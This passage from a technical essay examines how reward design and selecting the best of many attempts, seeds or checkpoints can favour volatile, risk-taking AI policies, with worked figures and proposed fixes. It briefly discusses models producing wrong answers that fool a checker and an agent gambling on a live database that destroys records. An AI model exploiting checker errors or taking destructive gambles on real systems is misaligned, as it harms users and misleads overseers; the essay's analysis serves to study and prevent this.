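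All the models learned with TailRL, so only their rewards differed. TailRL takes the logarithm of the chance that the reward exceeds a threshold, and maximises the average of this logarithm over every possible threshold. A pass/fail reward has only one threshold, so TailRL maximises log p, where p is the chance of passing. The table shows the approximate share of test images on which each model's preferred box met a given standard.

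| Overlap required in the test | Trained on the overlap | Trained on passing 0.5 | Trained on passing 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 2% | 24% |

Each pass/fail model did well up to its own pass mark and badly beyond it. More attempts per image during training didn't close the gap, because the reward still recorded only whether each box passed. This is good evidence that a model trained with a threshold stops improving its results once they pass. The figures don't show how bad the failed boxes were, so we can't tell whether the pass/fail models also took long shots on difficult images.

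A pass/fail reward also leaves training with nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a hard task fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes this as the most common failure in its experiments and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method also depends on a graded reward, and they leave tasks with pass/fail rewards to future work.

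### When failed attempts are free

Seeking variance is right when a reliable checker can discard the failures before they do any harm. That isn't possible if the agent attempts the database rebuild on the live system, where each attempt has a 5% chance of a fix and a 20% chance of destroying records. If the two outcomes are independent, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one fix and an 89% chance of losing the records. With a fix worth 1 and lost records worth −2, the average result is about −1.4.

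Now suppose the agent makes the ten attempts on separate copies, and a checker tests whether each attempt fixes the bug and leaves the records intact. Each attempt has a 4% chance of passing both tests, so ten attempts produce a safe fix 34% of the time and otherwise do no damage, which makes the same reckless attempts worth making. But if the checker tests only whether the bug is fixed, one in five of the fixes it accepts will destroy the records when somebody applies it to the real system.

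A checker's mistakes matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. About half of the accepted answers are wrong. With 100 attempts, at least one answer passes about 87% of the time, but the user gets a right answer only about 44% of the time. If 30% of the model's answers were right, about 98% of the accepted ones would be. Training can make this worse, because a method that gives extra weight to rare successes also gives it to rare wrong answers that fool the checker.

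*What Broke & Why* prefers rule-based checkers to learned ones because a model can exploit a learned checker's errors. Even a rule-based check can leave something out. The organisers of the GPU contest noted that Yuksekgonul and colleagues' winning program stores some numbers at low precision. The contest rules allowed this, but it could make the program unstable in full-scale use. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the single-cell result, cautioned that better scores on such tests don't always lead to better biological insight.

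### A model that gets only one attempt

Variety that helps a model when it has many attempts may make its answer worse for a user who receives only one. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, an earlier pass@k method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with 32 attempts from 40.0% to 44.8%, but lowered its score with one attempt from 24.5% to 22.9%. Their own method improved both scores but made the model less reliable on some easy problems, which went from always solved to usually solved more often (3%) than the reverse (1%).

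Training for the best attempt can also improve single attempts. In another experiment from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a small model rewrote slow programs to make them faster. An incorrect program scored 0 and a correct one scored its speed-up, so copying the original always scored 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Those faster programs would have had to run at least 36 times as fast as the originals, on average, for the mean score across all attempts to reach 1.

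Models trained with GRPO and a similar method learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward was just under 1. The model trained with TailRL kept trying riskier rewrites, and its average reward reached 2.92. It produced more incorrect programs, but it had become good enough at rewriting that its average attempt beat a copy, so rewriting was no longer a long shot. A user with one attempt gains from the riskier model if they can test the program and fall back on the original, but may prefer the copy if they would install the program untested.

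On a task that required clicking the right part of a screen, TailRL and an ordinary method did about equally well with one attempt, but TailRL needed only 4 or 8 attempts to match the ordinary method's result with 1,024. ReMax also improved play in games that the agent could not replay, and the tests on the small games used only the agent's preferred move. A mild preference for the best attempt can evidently help a model learn without making its single attempts worse.

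All of these experiments involved answers, programs or simulated games, where a failed attempt harmed nobody. They show that training a model for the best of several attempts can make its single answers less reliable. They don't test whether an agent trained this way would take more dangerous actions when it has only one attempt and failure does real damage.

A developer could state the number of attempts in the prompt during training, so that the model learns to take risks only when it has several. This might not work well, because Mohamadi and colleagues' models adjusted only slightly to penalties stated in the prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty because it trains a model for a single problem and needs only the solution, so the developer can discard the model afterwards, along with whatever habits it has learned.

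## Keeping the best of many training runs

Developers can also keep the best of many trained models, instead of the best of many attempts by one model. They start several training runs from different random starting points, known as seeds, and save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during each run. They then test the checkpoints and keep the top scorer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open language model, reports that scores from one stage varied noticeably with the seed and that the developers kept the best single run for each model size.

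If the test is short, picking the training run with the highest score can favour a risky policy, even when training counted every gain and loss in full and didn't reward risk-taking.

### A hundred candidates

Suppose a developer has 100 trained policies. Fifty are steady, each with an average outcome of 50 and a spread of 2 across episodes. The other fifty are volatile, each with a worse average of 48 and a spread of 10.

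The developer tests each policy once. The highest of fifty draws lies about 2.25 spreads above the average by the best-of-n formula, so the highest steady score is about 54.5 and the highest volatile score is about 70.5. The developer keeps the policy that scored 70.5, which goes on to average 48.

Averaging several tests helps because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests.

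| Tests per policy | Best steady score | Best volatile score | Chance of keeping a volatile policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 70.5 | almost 100% |
| 25 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 97% |
| 100 | 50.45 | 50.25 | 30% |
| 400 | 50.2 | 49.1 | under 0.1% |

The two groups' best scores are level at about

(2.25 × (10 − 2) / (50 − 48))² = 81 tests.

If the averages differed by 1 point instead of 2, it would take about 324 tests. More candidates also raise the number, because the luckiest candidate in a larger group tends to be luckier. With 500 policies of each kind and a 2-point difference, it would take about 148 tests.

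### Luck, gambling and unstable training

A policy can rank first because its score was lucky, because it gambles, or because the training method gives very different results from run to run. These causes have different consequences.

If all 100 policies were steady, the winner would score about 55 and average 50 afterward. Choosing it would leave the developer no worse off, since the other policies are just as good. A gambling policy also scores lower when retested, but its results keep varying widely, and its users bear the bad ones.

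The best run of an unstable training method can produce a policy that really is better. Suppose every policy gives the same result in every episode, but one training method produces policies worth 50 on average with a spread of 2 between runs, and another produces policies worth 48 with a spread of 10. The best of fifty policies from the second method is worth about 70.5 in every episode, and the developer is right to keep it. But it would be a mistake to expect another run of the same method to reach 70.5, or to publish that figure as typical.

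### What selection favours in theory

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the lucky score in general terms. If someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three options, all worth zero, whose estimates have a spread of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, a pattern Smith and Winkler reaffirmed in 2007 when they corrected some of their simulated figures.

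The optimizer's curse can occur even when all options are equally risky. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which competitors' results follow bell curves with different averages and spreads. As the number of competitors grows without limit, the winner is likely to be the one with the widest spread, whatever its average.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that top performers can be worse on average than those just below them. In their model, early luck makes later success more likely, as when a song gains listeners because it is already popular. The result holds only if the strength of this feedback varies more between competitors than merit does. *A normative theory of luck* gives an example from 8,297 acts in the American music charts. Acts that reached a position between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position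 for their next single, ahead of acts that reached the top 20.

The hundred policies show a similar pattern without any feedback. A policy that scored 50 on a single test has an 84% chance of being steady. One that scored 55 has a 78% chance of being volatile, and one that scored above 60 is almost certainly volatile. A developer who can test each policy only once would do better to keep a policy that scored 50 than one that scored 70.

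#### When the winner takes all

Repeatedly copying the winner can spread a preference for risk through a whole population, but only under certain conditions. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, study players who inherit a choice of lottery. In each generation, the players form random groups, each player draws a result from their lottery, and only the player with the highest result in each group reproduces.

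One of their examples compares a sure result of 1 with a gamble that gives 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, which also averages 1. In groups of two, the sure result beats the gamble two-thirds of the time, so the gamblers die out. In larger groups, the gamblers do better because only one of them has to be lucky. In groups of five or more, they win more than their share whatever the mix of players, so they take over.

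Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups the winning lottery is the one that "tail dominates" the others, meaning it has a better chance than they do of reaching any score above some high level. In the example with 100 candidates, volatile policies tail dominate steady ones because the wider of two bell curves always has the better chance of a very high score. A policy whose scores are spread out only by occasional disasters has no such advantage.

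The result is weaker if the whole population competes at once and a single winner produces the next generation. Suppose one lottery gives 1 or 2 with equal chance and another gives 0 or 2. The first is better, but in a large population some players of each lottery draw a 2, so the winner could come from either group. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that a lottery takes over in a large population if it can produce results that its rival can never reach. Similarly, if many policies get full marks on a test, the top score doesn't distinguish between them.

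### Copying the best during training

Population-based training selects among agents while they are still learning. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues trained 10 to 80 game-playing agents side by side, each with its own settings, such as the step size for each update. At intervals, the method scores each agent on its last ten episodes. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth copies the network and settings of a random agent from the top fifth, changes the settings slightly and continues training. At the end, the method returns the agent with the highest score.

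The copying step can reduce the share of volatile policies. Suppose a developer applied this rule to the 100 candidates, scoring each on ten episodes, and that copies keep the same average and spread. Volatile policies would make up about 52% of the top fifth but all of the bottom fifth, because a wide spread produces very bad scores as well as very good ones. One round of copying would cut their share of the population from 50% to about 40%, and further rounds would reduce it more. If every agent instead copied the single top scorer, the whole population would probably become volatile at once. The final step, returning the highest scorer, also favours any volatile policies that remain.

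Whether candidates keep their old scores also matters. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulate 50 firms, about half of them skilled, whose performance is skill plus luck. In each round, new firms replace the worst tenth. When luck is permanent and occasionally enormous, the share of skilled firms first rises and then falls back towards half, because only extremely lucky firms survive for long. When luck is redrawn every round, the share keeps rising. Population-based training is closer to the second case, since each agent has to do well again in its latest episodes.

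Jaderberg and colleagues write that the method quickly spreads agents that are "lucky in environment exploration". This luck is useful because an agent that stumbles on a good strategy keeps it. They report the score of the best agent in the population, which on a set of 3D maze games rose from 93% of human performance with randomly chosen settings to 106% with the method. They also used it to train translation models, selecting them on one set of sentences and testing them on another. The gain was 0.52 points on the first set and 0.35 on the second, so some of the apparent improvement may have been luck.

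The method also favours whatever scores well now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this can lower performance later, since good hand-made schedules often keep update steps large for much of training before shrinking them.

Developers only recently began using population-based training on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, compared populations of eight models with eight independent runs on puzzles, reasoning and tasks that involve using software. Their validation scores were noisy, so they replaced a model only when it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best by a set margin. Replacements could also come from old checkpoints with high scores, so a checkpoint that scored well by luck might be reused. In all four comparisons, the populations were still more successful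 on average than the independent runs on separate test tasks, but Xu and colleagues did not measure risk-taking.

### How much real runs vary

The same model can get very different scores each time it takes a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 tests would overstate a model's accuracy by about 9 points.

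In practice, the scores used to select the best version often overstate its performance. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly edits the software around a language model and keeps edits that raise its score. Three winning versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when chosen, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on fresh tests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports a similar gap for models that rewrote their own instructions. When 16 test items decided which versions to keep, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

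Results vary between training runs as well as between tests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot policies that learned by imitation. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 attempts out of 10, while another scored 0 in both of its tests, which suggests a real difference between the policies. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed scored 7 and then, six days later, 2, so the first test alone would have made it look much better than it was.

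For language models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usually quoted error, which covers only the choice of test questions. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the scores of two methods each varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points across three seeds. Scores varied less in *MLToolBench* (2026), which reports standard deviations of 1 point or less across three reinforcement learning runs, although all three started from the same partly trained model.

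Keeping the best checkpoint can also bring a real improvement. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents try to improve a small language model, then compared the final checkpoint with the one that had scored best on a proxy test. With Claude Code, the selected checkpoint was better by 1.4 to 3.2 points in all five subjects on separate benchmarks. With Codex, the two checkpoints gave identical results.

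None of these studies measured whether the winning policy took more risks than the losers, so the claim that selection produces gambling policies rests on theory. Many of them were unlikely to find such an effect because they marked each answer right or wrong. On such a test, two models that are right equally often have about the same spread in their scores, so there is little difference in volatility for selection to act on. The effect is more likely to appear in agents that trade, control robots or carry out long tasks scored on a scale. A direct test would train many agents in a game with both steady and volatile strategies, select some based on one episode and others based on several hundred, and compare the spread of their results in new episodes.

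### Testing before choosing

The simplest fix is to test the winner again on fresh episodes. This gives an unbiased score but may come too late to improve the choice. If the developer tests all 100 policies once, shortlists the top five and tests those 400 times each, the shortlist will almost always contain only volatile policies. The final scores will show their true averages of about 48, but the developer will already have discarded the steady policies.

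*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* found a similar limit in practice. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But a rule that chose a version using half of the items and confirmed it on the other half did not produce better models than keeping the top scorer.

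Fresh tests can still help when selection continues over many rounds. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, one lucky score set the standard so high that the process rejected the next eight candidates. The experimenters therefore began retesting each accepted version before judging the next candidate.

Running more episodes for every candidate improves the choice, but testing 100 policies 400 times each takes 40,000 episodes. A developer can do better with fewer by allowing for the noise in each score. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. Suppose the developer knows from experience that policies' true averages follow a bell curve around 49 with a spread of 1. The adjustment multiplies each score's distance from 49 by 1/(1 + s²), where s is the policy's spread. The best steady score falls from 54.5 to 50.1 and the best volatile score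 from 70.5 to 49.2, so the developer keeps a steady policy after a single test. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same reversal, in which a cut-off on raw scores admits too many candidates from the noisier group and a Bayesian evaluator does the opposite. However, the developer has to know each policy's spread, which takes several tests to estimate.

#### Ranking by the bad results

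Ranking policies by a low percentile penalises volatility. Nine results in ten are above 47.4 for a steady policy and above 35.2 for a volatile one. This 12-point gap is much easier to detect than the 2-point gap between their averages. If the developer tests each policy ten times and ranks it by its worst result, the best steady policy will typically score about 49 and the best volatile one about 44. Ten tests per policy are enough to make the right choice this way, whereas ranking by average would take more than 81.

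This ranking can be too cautious. It would place a steady policy slightly above one with an average of 60 and a spread of 10, although most users would gladly accept that much spread for 10 more points. It also misses rare disasters. Suppose a policy scores 52 in 99% of episodes and loses 200 in the rest, for an average of about 49.5. Ten tests have a 90% chance of including no disaster, and the policy's worst result would then be 52, which ranks it above every steady policy. Testing more episodes would help, but a developer who worries about rare disasters should also test deliberately in conditions likely to cause them.

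#### Averaging instead of choosing

Developers sometimes combine several training runs by averaging the weights of the resulting networks. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the developers of the OLMo 2 language models merged several runs to make the two larger versions but picked a single run for the smallest. Merging checkpoints can also make training progress easier to measure. *MaP* (2025) found that merging four checkpoints at a time raised the rank correlation between training progress and scores on one benchmark from 0.58 to 0.85.

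Merging doesn't always produce a better model. In *Tulu 3*, the best merged model was about as good as the best single run. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of 22 merged versions was better all round than the checkpoint its developers had already selected. Keeping the best of 22 mergers would also be another round of selection. The evidence here doesn't show whether merging makes a policy less likely to gamble.

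Averaging the scores of several runs is the right way to compare training methods, because the average is what someone who uses a method once can expect. Comparing the methods from the same starting points also helps. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points across seeds, because a good or bad seed affected both alike.

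### Why changing the reward is not enough

Every policy in the example could have learned from a graded reward with no pass mark, no floor and no early ending. The developer ends up choosing volatile policies because it tests them too little, so correcting the training reward would not fix the problem.

The reward does affect how many volatile policies there are to choose from and how volatile they are. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) use the same objective as the methods that favour the best attempt, but they set b below zero, so the objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward instead of adding it. They found that this could make policies less variable and more robust to changes in the environment in simulated control tasks.

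Suppose such training raised the volatile policies' average from 48 to 49 and cut their spread from 10 to 4. After one test each, the best volatile policy would score about 58 and the best steady one 54.5. The developer would still keep the worse policy, but the mistake would do less harm.
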